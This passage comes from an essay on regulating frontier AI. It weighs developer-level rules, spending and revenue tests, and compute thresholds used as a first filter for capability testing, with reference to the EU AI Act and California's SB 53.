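If the law regulates developers rather than individual models, regulators don't have to decide which FLOP belong to which model. The law can also cover models that a company uses only internally. Ord points out that the EU's threshold requires oversight only once a model is on the market, so a company could use inference to greatly improve its internal models without anyone outside knowing. A rule for companies could require them to disclose what their best systems can do and how they plan to improve those systems in the near term.

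Spending and revenue are easier to audit than FLOP, at least for companies that publish their accounts, but they are less closely tied to what a model can do. A threshold of $1 billion a year in research compute would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but not Z.ai or MiniMax. Under California's revenue test, a well-funded laboratory that hadn't sold anything yet would get the lightest treatment.

A developer test works best for duties that belong to an organisation, such as security, incident reporting and disclosure of internal models. A regulator can't use it to decide which of a company's models to evaluate.

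### Compute as a first filter

The most widely supported fix is to use compute only to decide which models get a closer look. The joint essay from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's policy writers gives three reasons: developers allocate compute before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable across companies. No capability test has all three advantages. Ansari similarly concludes that thresholds are a useful first screen but can't be the whole regime.

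Under the EU's AI Act, developers can already rebut the presumption that a model above the compute threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. To go further, a regulator would add a fixed set of tests and use the results to decide which duties apply. Ord notes that the Act allows a move to capability thresholds but California's SB 53 doesn't.

Tests also have errors, because a model's score depends on its inference budget and on the software around it. A regulator that tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with only the standard harness would have badly underestimated it. Tests for dangerous abilities should therefore use tools and a large, stated inference budget, and the regulator should repeat them when methods for using inference improve. This makes each test expensive and leaves room for argument about whether the tester tried hard enough.

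The filter can be cheap and fairly crude. If exceeding the compute threshold leads only to a test, a developer whose model is flagged by mistake pays for that test rather than for years of compliance. Regulators can then set the threshold lower than one that triggers full duties, perhaps at 10^24 FLOP, which would have sent R1 and gpt-oss-120b for testing. Small models distilled from much larger ones would still fall below it. To find those, a regulator would need a power like the Commission's to designate a model whatever its compute, and someone to watch for models that perform far better than their training compute suggests.
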